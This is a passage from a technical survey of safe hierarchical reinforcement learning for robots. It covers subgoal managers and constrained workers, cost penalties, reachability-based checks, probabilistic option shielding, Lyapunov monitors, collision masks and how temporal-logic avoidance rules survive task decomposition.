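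Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, came closer to testing the worst possible manager. They trained an adversary to make a four-legged robot fall by changing its velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second and its turning commands by up to 0.5 radians per second. The robot's walking policy was very robust and had helped win an underground robotics competition. The adversary could not make the robot fall by changing commands alone, but it could when it also added either small errors to the robot's sense of its own orientation or small forces on its feet.

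This is encouraging for a worker that has practised a narrow range of requests thoroughly. But a velocity command is a much smaller request than "go to the far side of the wet patch", and the test counted falls rather than measuring cost against a limit. The combined attacks also suggest that a worker that passes a test of difficult requests under ideal conditions may still fail when its sensor readings are slightly wrong.

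No published experiment appears to have trained a manager on task reward alone above a frozen, constrained worker and tracked the worker's cost. Gorbov and colleagues removed the manager's safety terms in one comparison, but their worker kept learning, so the results could reflect changes in the subgoals, the worker, or both.

A decisive test would train a worker to meet its cost limit on a known mixture of subgoals, freeze it, and then train a manager above it on task reward while measuring the worker's cost per subgoal. Because the worker can't change, any steady rise in cost would have to come from the manager's choice of subgoals, including the states those subgoals leave the worker in.

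*When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Li, 2026) offers two useful controls, although it studied whether better commands could reduce a frozen walking policy's energy use.

- Li restarts the simulator from the same saved state and changes only the command. With subgoals at 4 and 10 metres, this would show directly whether distance persuades the worker to cross.
- Li compares a learned choice of commands with a random one that uses each command equally often. Here, this would separate choosing costly subgoals more often from choosing them in the states where they do most damage.

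The second control mattered in Li's results. In one test, choosing the ideal command in each state would have saved 5.2 per cent of the robot's mechanical work, but a learned choice saved only 0.55 per cent more than the matched random choice.

The test should also include a manager trained to maximise the worker's cost, as a worst case. Shi and colleagues found that the adversary's objective matters. When they trained it only to minimise the walking policy's reward, the robot followed its commands badly but did not fall. Random tests may also miss the problem. In a simpler example, random pushes never toppled a robot in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same maximum force always did.

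### Charging the manager for the worker's cost

The obvious fix is to subtract the worker's cost from the manager's reward. If a wet crossing saves time worth 5 units of reward but incurs a cost of 6, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost leaves a net reward of −1, so the manager has no reason to request it. The penalty is based on the cost the worker actually incurred, so it also covers costly subgoals that become common and unfamiliar subgoals whose cost the worker underestimated. However, the manager can learn from the penalty only after causing the harm at least once.

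A fixed penalty on the manager has the same weakness as a fixed penalty on the worker. If the crossing saved time worth 8, the manager would request it again. Gorbov and colleagues use an adjustable multiplier instead, as they do for subgoals behind obstacles.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments, choosing waypoints partly for low cost reduced the constrained worker's mean cost in all 12 combinations of map and difficulty. The worker had exceeded its cost limit on two maps, and these waypoints brought it back under the limit on one of them. Parimi and Williams's mission-wide risk budget has a similar effect. In their two-dimensional example with several robots, the robots took wide detours around the hazard when the budget was zero and cut through the middle when it was looser.

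### Limits for every subgoal

Another repair is to require $V_c(s,g) \le d$ for every subgoal instead of on average. The mean cost per leg is then at most $d$ whichever subgoals the manager chooses, though the total cost still grows with the number of legs. In the 90/10 example, the worker would have to find a lower-cost way to reach the high-cost 10% of subgoals or not go to them.

This needs a separate multiplier for each combination of state and subgoal. The subgoal is already part of the worker's input, so methods that learn a multiplier for every state should extend to it. Zhang and colleagues propose a more stable way to train such a network. After each change to the policy, they train the network to match the target

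$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s) = \max\{0,\ \lambda(s) + \rho F(s)\},$$

where $F(s)$ measures future violations from state $s$ and $\rho$ sets the size of the correction. A further penalty on the square of the violation takes effect at once, while the multiplier is still catching up.

The guarantee still covers only starting states that can occur in training, so it does not extend to unfamiliar subgoals. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a multiplier network can lose valid penalties it has learned for hazardous states when changes in the policy's behaviour shift the training data. In a hierarchy, this could happen if the manager avoided a hazardous subgoal for a while and later returned to it.

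There may also be no policy that satisfies a fixed bound in every state, as *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out. For example, a robot already in the middle of the wet patch cannot leave it without another wet step. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests capping the multiplier, which would otherwise grow forever in such states.

### Penalising subgoals that the worker cannot reach

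Hierarchical Actor-Critic discourages infeasible subgoals through "subgoal testing", which in some attempts penalizes the manager if the worker fails to reach the subgoal within $H$ tries. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) sets this penalty at $-H$. The method's hindsight records relabel each subgoal as the state the worker reached, so they contain no information about states it never reaches.

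Suppose $H=10$ and the hindsight records give a subgoal a value of −3. If one record in five is a failed test, the critic learns a value of about $(4\times(-3)-10)/5=-4.4$. For a point behind a wall, every relevant record is a failed test, so the value is −10 and the manager learns to avoid that point. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) acknowledges that the two kinds of record can conflict when the worker reaches a subgoal in one episode and misses it in another.

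*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, giving the manager a positive return only if the worker reaches the subgoal. Otherwise, the method records a return of zero and treats the episode as finished, so the manager also loses all later reward. If the worker reached any waypoints, a second record credits the manager as if the last one had been the subgoal. If the manager sets the lift as the subgoal and the robot gets only as far as the lobby, the manager therefore learns that the lobby is a good subgoal and the lift is not.

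Both methods judge a subgoal by whether the worker reaches it, not by whether it does so safely, so they could make the problem of distant subgoals worse. In the first example, the worker stays put when the subgoal is 4 metres away and crosses the wet floor when it is 10 metres away. The manager would get a penalty or a zero for the 4-metre subgoal, even though the robot stayed dry, and full credit for the 10-metre one. A designer could prevent this by counting a subgoal as reached only if the worker obeyed its constraint on the way.

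The exploration policy in *Strict Subgoal Execution* would also need care, because a third of the time it picks a subgoal from the least familiar part of the goal space, where the worker's cost estimates are likely to be least accurate.

### Keeping subgoals near

Nearby subgoals limit the reward the worker can get for progress. If every subgoal is at most 5 metres away, crossing the patch brings the worker a reward of at most 5 and a penalty of 6, so it never crosses. Gorbov and colleagues keep subgoals near by training a network to learn which states lie within one manager interval of each other, and penalising the manager for choosing others. They add that their safety model is more accurate for nearby subgoals because its input covers only nearby obstacles.

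The penalty for distance is soft, so a large enough task reward can still outweigh it. Distance is also measured in steps, which doesn't account for constraint violations along the route. A dry spot across the patch counts as near if the robot can drive straight there through the water, even if the dry route would take three intervals.

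## Checking subgoals and options before the worker receives them

A check between the manager and the worker can predict what will happen on the way to a subgoal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, 2024) distinguishes pre-shielding, which restricts an agent's choices before it picks one, from post-shielding, which stops an unsafe choice afterwards. Both can work on a manager's waypoints but need a reliable prediction for each one.

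### The worst margin on the best path

Let $m(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, for example the robot's distance from the wet patch in metres, with negative values inside the patch. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, looks for the path that keeps the robot as clear of the patch as possible and records the smallest margin along it:

$$M^*(s) = \max_\pi\, \min_{t\ge 0}\, m(s_t).$$

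The heavy robot in the earlier braking example is 0.5 metres from the patch and needs 0.72 metres to stop. If it can't steer away, its margin is 0.5 but its $M^*$ is −0.22, because even the hardest braking leaves it 0.22 metres inside the patch.

The smallest margin on a path is either the present one or the smallest of the later ones, which gives the recursion

$$M^*(s) = \min\big\{\,m(s),\ \max_a M^*(s')\,\big\},$$

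where $s'$ is the state after action $a$. A cost critic adds up costs, but this recursion keeps only the worst moment. A long drive half a metre from the water therefore has the same value as a short one, and no amount of careful driving can make up for one step into the patch.

The states with $M^*(s)\ge 0$ are those from which the robot can avoid the water forever. They form an invariant set, since from each of them at least one action leads to another state in the set. This is the largest invariant safe set, because from any state outside it the robot will get wet whatever it does. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) also allows for disturbances such as wind, and counts a state as safe only if some controller can keep the system safe under the worst of them.

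Engineers traditionally compute this value on a grid of states. According to Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, grids have been practical only for systems with up to six dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, six dimensions already need a trillion points. An agent can instead learn the value from experience, as it learns a critic, but the recursion above has too many solutions for that. For a robot parked one metre from the water it reads $M = \min\{1, M\}$, which is true for $M=1$ but also for $M=-5$. Ganai and colleagues describe a discounted version that has only one solution:

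$$M(s) = (1-\gamma)\,m(s) + \gamma\,\min\big\{\,m(s),\ \max_a M(s')\,\big\}.$$

For the parked robot, this gives 1. However, the discount can hide a distant failure. Suppose the robot will unavoidably slide into the patch $n$ steps from now, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 from then on. The discounted value is $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this is positive from $n=7$ onwards, so a robot that will slide into the water in seven steps would pass as safe, even though the manager's next decision is ten steps away. With $\gamma=0.999$, the discount hides only failures at least 693 steps away.

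If the robot can skid at random, almost every state carries some risk, so the worst margin is no longer a useful measure. Ganai and colleagues describe a version that uses the probability of ever entering the forbidden set. This probability is 1 in a forbidden state. In any other state, it is the average probability over the possible next states, under the action that makes this average lowest. A designer can set a limit on this probability.

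### A test for one subgoal

A subgoal $g$ is acceptable if the worker reaches it before the manager's next decision, stays out of the forbidden set on the way, and can remain safe after it arrives. A classifier that looks only at the subgoal's own location, like the one in the method of Gorbov and colleagues, can't check the route. Let $\ell_g(s)$ be positive when the robot is inside the subgoal region and negative outside it. The whole test is then a single number,

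$$T(s,g) = \max_{t\le k}\ \min\Big\{\ \ell_g(s_t),\ \ M^*(s_t),\ \ \min_{\tau\le t} m(s_\tau)\Big\},$$

and the subgoal passes if $T\ge 0$. Without the middle term, this is the standard value for a reach-avoid task (a task of reaching a target region without entering a forbidden one on the way), which Ganai and colleagues give with the signs reversed.

The middle term matters when the robot arrives too fast. In the earlier doorway example, the robot reaches the subgoal region without touching anything, but it needs 4.5 metres to stop and has only 2. This gives $M^*=-2.5$, so the subgoal fails the check.

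Arriving on time is a condition for progress, not safety. A worker that stops short on dry tile fails to reach the subgoal but does no harm. A designer who cares only about safety could therefore drop $\ell_g$ and require only that the robot stay dry for $k$ steps and finish in a state with $M^*\ge0$. But a worker that never moves would pass this test for every subgoal.

### What some policy could do and what this worker will do

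Suppose the waypoint is on the far side of the wet patch and a dry detour is short enough to finish in time. The waypoint passes a test that uses the best possible path, but if this worker always drives straight at its target, it will go through the water.

Ganai and colleagues keep these ideas apart by defining a safe set for each policy. The largest safe set is the union of them all, so a state belongs to it if even one policy could stay safe from there. To find out what the worker will do, the recursion has to use the worker's own action instead of the best one:

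$$M_{\text{worker}}(s,g) = \min\big\{\,m(s),\ M_{\text{worker}}(s',g)\,\big\}.$$

The route in the test should also be the one the worker would take. What happens after it arrives is less clear, because the manager will then choose a new subgoal. There has to be a further subgoal that this worker can pursue safely, and another after that. The worker doesn't have to be safe if it keeps pursuing the old subgoal, and it isn't enough that a better worker could stay safe. If the robot has an emergency controller that can take over at any time, it is enough that that controller can keep the robot safe.

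Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, check a given policy without knowing how the world works. They train a network to predict the next state and compare its predictions with real trajectories that they kept aside. From the errors, they work out how wide a band around each prediction must be to contain a chosen share of real trajectories, here 90 per cent. If the bands for all $K$ steps stay clear of the unsafe states, the starting state passes. After testing $N$ starting states, they give a lower bound on the probability of $K$ safe steps:

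$$\Big(\text{share that pass} - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\,\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of trajectories that may leave the bands, and $\delta$ allows for the chance that the chosen starting states are unrepresentative. The experiments used $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With these values, the bound is only about 0.83 even if every starting state passes. That may be acceptable for a single subgoal, but with a possible failure rate of 17 per cent for each, the bound gives no useful guarantee for a delivery with 20 subgoals.

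In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, policies that Ma and colleagues trained to pass their check had strong guarantees for 50 steps or more, while other methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20. In some drone tasks, two of the other methods did well on the check, but only because the drone had learned to stay in place. The guarantees hold only if the starting states used in the check come from the same distribution as those in deployment. In a hierarchy, the manager decides where the worker starts each subgoal, so this distribution changes whenever the manager does.

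### Probabilistic Option Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns how likely an option is to run safely from beginning to end. The method starts from an existing shield for primitive actions, which combines written safety rules with sensor readings to compute $P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)$, the probability that one action is safe. If a rule forbids wet tile and the camera gives a 20 per cent chance that the next tile is wet, driving forward has a 0.8 probability of being safe.

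The safety of an option is the expected product of the safeties of its steps:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T_o$ is the number of steps before the option ends. If an option always takes three steps with safeties of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, its safety is 0.72. If it can unfold in several ways, the formula averages the products over all of them.

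Multiplying the steps' safety probabilities is correct only if the steps are independent once the path is known. Suppose the camera data give a 90 per cent probability that a corridor is dry, and the option drives five steps along it. The whole corridor is either dry or wet, so the option is safe with probability 0.9, but multiplying gives $0.9^5 = 0.59$. This error is on the cautious side, but it penalises long options more than short ones.

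The product leads to a recursion much like the one for an option's cost:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

After one step, the option ends with probability $\beta_o(s')$, and nothing unsafe can then happen under it. Otherwise it continues, and the rest of the run must also be safe. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within $N$ steps, this equation has exactly one solution. Applying the equation $N$ times to any initial guess gives this solution, because every run has ended by then and the guess no longer affects the result.

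Solving the equation directly would require a model of the world, so the method trains a critic instead. After each step, the critic's estimate for the current option moves towards the target

$$y = P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big].$$

Suppose a step has a safety of 0.9, the option continues, and the critic's safety estimate for the rest of the option is 0.8. The target is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the old estimate was 0.6 and the step size is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.72 − 0.6) = 0.612.

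The critic estimates what the worker will do from runs of the option itself. Its estimate doesn't depend on the manager's policy. A different manager may visit different states, but an option started in a given state is equally safe under any manager as long as the options stay fixed, as they do here. Ascari and colleagues can therefore train the critic in advance on data from any manager, or train it together with the manager.

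The method then changes the manager's probabilities. If $\Pi(o\mid s)$ is the manager's original probability of choosing option $o$, the new one is

$$\Pi^+(o\mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\,\Pi(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,o')\,\Pi(o'\mid s)}.$$

### Reweighting does not block

Weighting options by their safety makes unsafe ones less likely but doesn't forbid them. Suppose the manager chooses a shortcut with a safety of 0.2 90 per cent of the time, and a detour with a safety of 0.9 the rest of the time. Multiplying each option's probability by its safety gives 0.18 and 0.09, so the manager still takes the shortcut 67 per cent of the time. Its chance of a violation falls from 73 to 57 per cent. Blocking every option with a safety below 0.5 would reduce it to 10 per cent.

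A manager that gets more reward from the short cut can also learn to compensate for the reweighting. If it raises its original preference from 90 to 99 per cent, it takes the short cut 96 per cent of the time after reweighting. Only an option with a safety of exactly zero is certain never to run. If every option has a safety of 0.1, reweighting changes nothing, because only their relative safety affects the result.

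### Results on two city maps

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a goal without entering a military zone or a cell occupied by a pedestrian. Half the episodes took place during school time, when pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The agent observed its position and whether it was school time. Each of its four hand-written options took it to the next intersection in one compass direction.

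The large map had 43 by 43 cells, eight pedestrians and the military zone, so the safe route was a long detour. The stochastic map had 23 by 23 cells and three pedestrians, but with probability 0.3 at each step the agent had to repeat its previous action, so it might run into the pedestrians even if it tried to turn away at the last moment. Each method trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over ten runs.

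| Map and method compared | Fewer violations with critic trained in advance | Fewer violations with critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Large: options, no safety mechanism | Almost no violations left | 87% |
| Large: options, Lagrange multiplier | Almost no violations left | 83% |
| Stochastic: options, Lagrange multiplier | 99% | 80% |
| Stochastic: options, fixed penalty | 99% | 79% |
| Stochastic: shield on primitive actions | 98% | 75% |

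The new method also learned to reach the goal quickly on both maps. On the large map, only the two methods in the table did this as well. The others had few violations but didn't solve the task.

The comparison with the Lagrange multiplier is the most informative, because both methods used the same options. When Ascari and colleagues tuned the multiplier on the large map, the setting they chose had 773 violations per training run. Settings that raised the multiplier faster cut this to about 200 to 350, but the agent then rarely or never reached the goal. A fixed penalty was worse, since even the mildest one they tried stopped the agent from learning the task. A reduction of 83 per cent makes training safer, but if the multiplier did about as badly in the final runs, roughly 130 violations per run would remain.

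The figures for a critic trained in advance are harder to judge. A critic has to learn from some unsafe steps, so totals close to zero almost certainly leave out the violations that occurred during its training. That omission would matter if the critic trained on a real office floor rather than in a simulator.

The comparison with the shield on primitive actions supports looking further ahead, since that shield checks only the next step and the agent sometimes could not turn in time. But the two methods differ in more than the shield, because one agent chooses among four ready-made options and the other among five single-step actions. A closer comparison would have used an agent with the same options and a shield on each step of those options.

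The set-up also made the weakness of reweighting hard to see. Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, and nothing on the large map moved at random, so an option there was almost always either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. Multiplying an unsafe option's weight by a number close to zero has nearly the same effect as blocking it. Every violation also ended the episode, so a manager that caused one lost the reward for reaching the goal. In other tasks, the manager could still earn that reward after a violation, as when a robot gets its wheels wet but delivers the parcel.

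### Options that end in a dead end

The recursion counts an option as safe once it ends, regardless of what the agent can do next. An option that drives the robot to the doorway at 3 metres per second gets a safety of 1, even though the robot is then certain to crash into the glass. A slower option with a 2 per cent risk of touching a wall on the way gets 0.98, so the rule slightly biases the manager towards the option that leads to the crash.

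Ascari and colleagues introduce their method with a similar case, in which a car accelerates towards a green light. The car may be safe at that moment but have too little distance to stop when the light turns red. Their method catches this if the same option is still running when the light changes, but not if the option ends just before. Their experiments could hardly reveal this failure, because the options ended at intersections and the agent could stop without first slowing down.

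One repair is to multiply the ending term by the probability of staying safe afterwards:

$$y = P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta_o(s')\,W(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big].$$

For the doorway, $W(s')$ is 0, so the fast option gets a safety of 0. However, $W$ depends on the options that the manager picks later. If $W$ is based on the manager's real choices, the critic becomes inaccurate whenever the manager changes. If it is based on the safest next option, it can be trained in advance but overestimates safety, just as a cost critic based on the lowest-cost next option underestimates cost. $W$ also needs a time limit, because where every option carries a small risk, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state.

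### Safe plans and workers that drift

*HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) addresses the case where the planner knows where the obstacles are but the worker doesn't follow the plan exactly. In its example, a sweeping robot has to reach its charger without hitting walls or cats. The planner sets a sequence of subgoals that passes the cats at a safe distance, but the worker learned only to reach subgoals quickly, so it may swing wide between two of them and hit a cat that the plan avoided.

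Their solution is to work out how far the worker can stray by training a network $L$ to behave as a Lyapunov function for the worker. $L$ should be zero at the subgoal, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the worker takes. If it does this, a robot that starts where $L$ is below some constant $C$ will stay in that region as it heads for the subgoal, because $L$ can't rise back to $C$. The network learns from the worker's recorded steps, so the region reflects how this worker actually behaves, not how an ideal one would.

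The regions have two uses.

1. While planning, the algorithm rejects any subgoal whose region contains an obstacle.
2. While driving, the robot heads for its next subgoal as long as it is inside that subgoal's region or the region of the last subgoal it reached. If it leaves the last region without entering the next, a shield sends it back to the last subgoal.

This shield needs no separate emergency controller, because the worker brings the robot back. But a region keeps the robot in only while the robot is heading for its centre. The robot can leave the region on the way to the next subgoal, and the shield reacts only after it has left. The planner should therefore keep some space between the regions and the obstacles.

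When Xiong and colleagues tested five trained networks, the required properties failed in at most 0.3 per cent of cases. But a region is certain to keep the robot inside only if the properties are true everywhere in it. They acknowledge that the method gives no verifiable guarantee, since they don't assume a known model of the robot.

They also added noise to the robot's perception, chosen to push it off course. In a narrow passage between cats, a deviation of more than 30 centimetres meant a collision. The deviation stayed below 15 centimetres as long as the attack didn't affect the input to the Lyapunov network. When the attack did affect that input, the first collision came with 4 centimetres of noise on 60 per cent of the steps. A check that relies on the same sensors as the worker can therefore fail at the same time as the worker.

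### How often robots with safe plans collided

*Model-free Neural Lyapunov Control for Safe Robot Navigation* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to more complex robots and measured how much a safe plan helps by itself. The planner always found a path clear of the hazards. One worker had trained with a penalty for entering hazards and could sense the eight nearest. Another had trained without hazards, together with its Lyapunov function. At every step, a monitor moved this second worker's target along the planned path to a point with no hazards in the region around it.

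The table gives results for the hardest maps, which had 128 hazards. Each cell shows the percentage of 100 episodes in which the robot entered a hazard, followed by the percentage in which it reached the goal.

| Robot | Penalised worker alone | Penalised worker with planned path | Lyapunov worker with planned path and monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping robot | 88 / 12 | 83 / 15 | 3 / 97 |
| Point | 9 / 0 | 45 / 9 | 6 / 94 |
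| Car | 79 / 2 | 98 / 2 | 2 / 98 |
| Four-legged robot | 9 / 0 | 44 / 10 | 8 / 92 |

When the penalised worker followed a safe plan, 44 to 98 per cent of episodes included a violation. The plan made violations more common for three of the four robots. Without a plan, the point and the four-legged robot had been fairly safe only because they never reached the goal, and the waypoints sent them past more hazards. This is strong evidence that constraining only the path doesn't prevent violations when the worker deviates from it.

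The evidence for the monitor itself is weaker, because the last column changes the worker as well as adding the check. No test gave the Lyapunov worker a planned path without the monitor. Slides on HiSaRL provide a little more evidence. Over 1,000 simulations in each of several tasks, Xiong and colleagues found significantly fewer violations with their protection than with a simple hierarchy.

The monitor usually made the robots slower. On the hardest maps, the four-legged robot took 881 steps on average to reach the goal, while the penalised worker took 505 in the few episodes where it succeeded. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues explain that the regions have to be small in narrow gaps, which makes the robot cautious. The regions are also approximate. For the car, the Lyapunov conditions held for only 97 per cent of sampled steps, and the extent of each region was set by a numerical search that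 could miss the furthest point.

### Generating safe subgoals and masking unsafe ones

A manager can also learn to propose safe subgoals. SPEIS, a method from 2024, generates subgoals inside the safe region on the way to a distant goal. A safe policy then pursues them and tries to keep its total cost within a limit. In simulated driving and robot tasks, this reduced collisions and kept success rates high. But a limit on total cost allows some violations, so the route to a subgoal may be unsafe even when the subgoal is well inside the safe region.

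If the manager chooses from a short list, the system can check every option. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) does this for a simulated car. Once a second, the manager picks one of 12 points along the car's possible routes, all within 20 metres. Before it picks, a network predicts for each point how the car and the five nearest vehicles will move over the next second. If the car's predicted path crosses another vehicle's, the system subtracts $10^8$ from the manager's score for that point, which makes its probability practically zero. Unlike reweighting by safety, this blocks the choice, and the manager can't learn to overcome it.

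Huang trained the worker for 500 episodes, then froze it before training the predictor, so the predictions apply to the same worker that does the driving. The mask took effect after episode 800 of 2,000. The table shows the results of 150 test drives, 50 at each of three types of turn or crossing.

| Version | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No collision check | 11.3% | 81.3% |
| Check assumes other vehicles keep their speed | 8.7% | 88.0% |
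| Check ignores how others react to the car's subgoal | 4.7% | 91.3% |
| Full check | 3.3% | 94.7% |

The full check reduced collisions from 17 to 5, a difference too large to be easily explained by chance. Predicting how other drivers react to the car's own plan may also have helped, but the difference there was only 7 collisions versus 5.

The worker lost reward for collisions in every version, but the manager's reward had no collision term and was higher when it chose distant points. Without the mask, more than one in ten drives still ended in a crash. This fits the earlier argument that distant subgoals can outweigh a worker's fixed penalty, although Huang didn't test whether that was the cause.

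The check covers only the next second. A car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop. A point can therefore pass the check even though a collision is already unavoidable, which is another instance of the dead-end problem. A longer prediction would help, but other drivers are harder to predict further ahead.

The mask also doesn't help if all 12 points fail the check. In exact arithmetic, subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged, so the manager chooses as if there were no mask. In single precision, rounding largely erases the differences between the scores, so the choice becomes almost random. Either way, the car drives towards a point where the system has just predicted a collision. A manager that uses masks therefore needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the list of points, such as braking hard. But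 stopping in the middle of an intersection may also cause a collision, so the check has to rule out the approach before the car gets there.

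## What happens to avoidance clauses when a temporal-logic task is divided

The checks described so far compare a subgoal with a fixed set of forbidden places. Real instructions often contain rules that stop applying partway through a task. For example, a robot may have to stay off wet floor throughout the task but out of the laboratory only until it has collected a badge. Temporal logic can state such rules exactly, and a program can divide the task into legs automatically. Whether the rules still hold after the division depends on how much of them each worker receives.

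### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on water", using "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and operators about time. Three of the time operators are enough to express most robot tasks.

- $\mathsf G\,p$ ("always $p$") means that $p$ is true at every step.
- $\mathsf F\,p$ ("eventually $p$") means that $p$ is true at some step.
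- $p\;\mathsf U\;q$ ("$p$ until $q$") means that $q$ is true at some step and $p$ is true at every step before it.

Suppose a parcel is addressed to a desk inside the lab. The whole instruction is

$$\mathsf G\,\neg\text{water}\;\wedge\;(\neg\text{lab}\;\mathsf U\;\text{badge})\;\wedge\;\mathsf F(\text{badge}\wedge\mathsf F\,\text{desk}).$$

In this example, the robot must never touch water, must not enter the lab until it has the badge, and must collect the badge and then reach the desk. *The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates what must happen from what must never happen. The lab clause combines both, because it temporarily bans the lab and also requires the badge.

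### From a formula to subtasks

A program can translate any LTL formula into a Büchi automaton, a diagram that tracks progress on the task. At every step the automaton reads which statements are true and moves to another state or stays in the current one. The robot satisfies the formula if the automaton keeps returning to an accepting state forever. The badge task needs three states besides the failure state.

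| Automaton state | Moves on at | Fails at | Worker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No badge yet | Badge | Water or lab | Reach the badge, avoid water and lab |
| Has the badge | Desk | Water | Reach the desk, avoid water |
| Delivered (accepting) | Nothing | Water | Stay dry |

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, read these tasks directly off the automaton. Let $\delta(q,a)$ be the state that follows $q$ when $a$ is the set of true statements. If the plan is to go from $q_i$ to $q_{i+1}$, the worker has to reach a state whose true statements are in $A_i^+$ and avoid those in $A_i^-$, where

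$$A_i^+=\{a:\delta(q_i,a)=q_{i+1}\},\qquad A_i^-=\{a\notin A_i^+:\delta(q_i,a)\ne q_i\}.$$

Each edge of the plan is therefore a reach-avoid task. *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) defines the edges of its task graph the same way.

In the last row of the table, "always" still applies after the delivery, so a robot that reaches the desk too fast and slides into a puddle behind it has violated the formula. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman formulations* treats reaching a goal while avoiding hazards both before and after as a separate problem, called reach-always-avoid.

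### Checking only when a leg ends

Suppose only the manager has the formula, and it updates the automaton once per leg, using the state in which the leg ends. On the first leg the robot drives through the lab, crosses a puddle and stops at the badge printer. On the second it drives to the desk. The automaton receives only "badge" and then "desk", so it accepts the delivery. If the manager had updated the automaton at every step, the automaton would have rejected the run as soon as the robot entered the lab. A manager that records cost only at its own decisions similarly misses any cost incurred between them.

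Even if the manager checks the state at every step, the robot can still violate an avoidance clause that the worker wasn't given. If the robot enters the puddle, the manager detects it immediately, but nothing the robot does afterwards can make "always dry" true again.

A clause can safely stay with the manager if nothing that happens during a leg can break it. For example, suppose reception must get its post before the finance office does, and the robot's hatch opens only at the end of a delivery option. The manager can enforce this rule alone by choosing the options in the right order. It can't enforce the clauses about avoiding water and the lab this way, because the robot can enter either at any step.

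The manager also needs the clause when it chooses between routes. In one of Jackermeier and Abate's examples, the robot may go to either a green or a yellow zone but must never touch a blue one, and yellow is the safer choice. A worker assigned to reach green can try to avoid blue on the way, but only the manager can choose yellow.

### Which clauses can be passed down

How much a worker needs to know depends on the type of clause.

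| Clause | Example | What the worker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid | Never touch water | The same forbidden set on every leg |
| Avoid until | No lab before the badge | A forbidden set that depends on the automaton state |
| Never both | Never visit both the workshop and the kitchen | A forbidden set that depends on past visits and on the plan |
| Count | At most two wet steps | The number of wet steps left |
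| Deadline | Deliver within 200 steps | The number of steps left |

The "never both" rule needs a record of past visits, like the earlier rule about the laboratory and the kitchen. The automaton keeps this record in three states, which show whether the robot has visited the workshop, the kitchen or neither. The record isn't enough, because the worker may have to avoid a room before the clause forbids it. If the parcel is for the kitchen and the robot has visited neither room, cutting through the workshop breaks no rule yet but makes the delivery impossible. Jackermeier and Abate's definition of $A_i^-$ covers this case, because it includes everything that would take the automaton off the planned path.

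That definition can also be too strict, since some departures from the plan do no harm. Jackermeier and Abate therefore forbid a departure only if it would reduce expected performance by at least a chosen threshold. In the kitchen example, the reduction is large, so the workshop stays forbidden as long as the learned value is accurate.

To count, an automaton needs one state for each possible number, so a limit of 25 wet steps takes 26 states. The numbers of states multiply when clauses combine. With the three states of the badge task and the three of the "never both" rule, the automaton could need $3\times3\times26=234$ states. A single number added to the agent's state can track the count instead, as Sootla and colleagues' remaining budget does. For deadlines, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) adds a timer that falls by one at each step, and treats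 the target as reached only if the timer is not yet below zero.

A limit on average cost or on the CVaR does not belong in the table, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trajectory, while these limits apply to many deliveries together. A designer who wants both kinds of rule has to combine the automaton with a constrained optimization problem.

### Copying the clause onto every edge

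SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), makes the scope of each clause visible. "Achieve" means eventually, "ensuring" means always, a semicolon means "and then", and "or" offers a choice. The badge task becomes

`((achieve badge) ensuring outside lab ; achieve desk) ensuring dry`

The brackets set how long each rule applies, as "until" does. The lab rule applies only to the part of the task in which the robot collects the badge, while the water rule applies to the whole task. Neither rule applies after the robot finishes the task, so SPECTRL omits the last row of the automaton's table.

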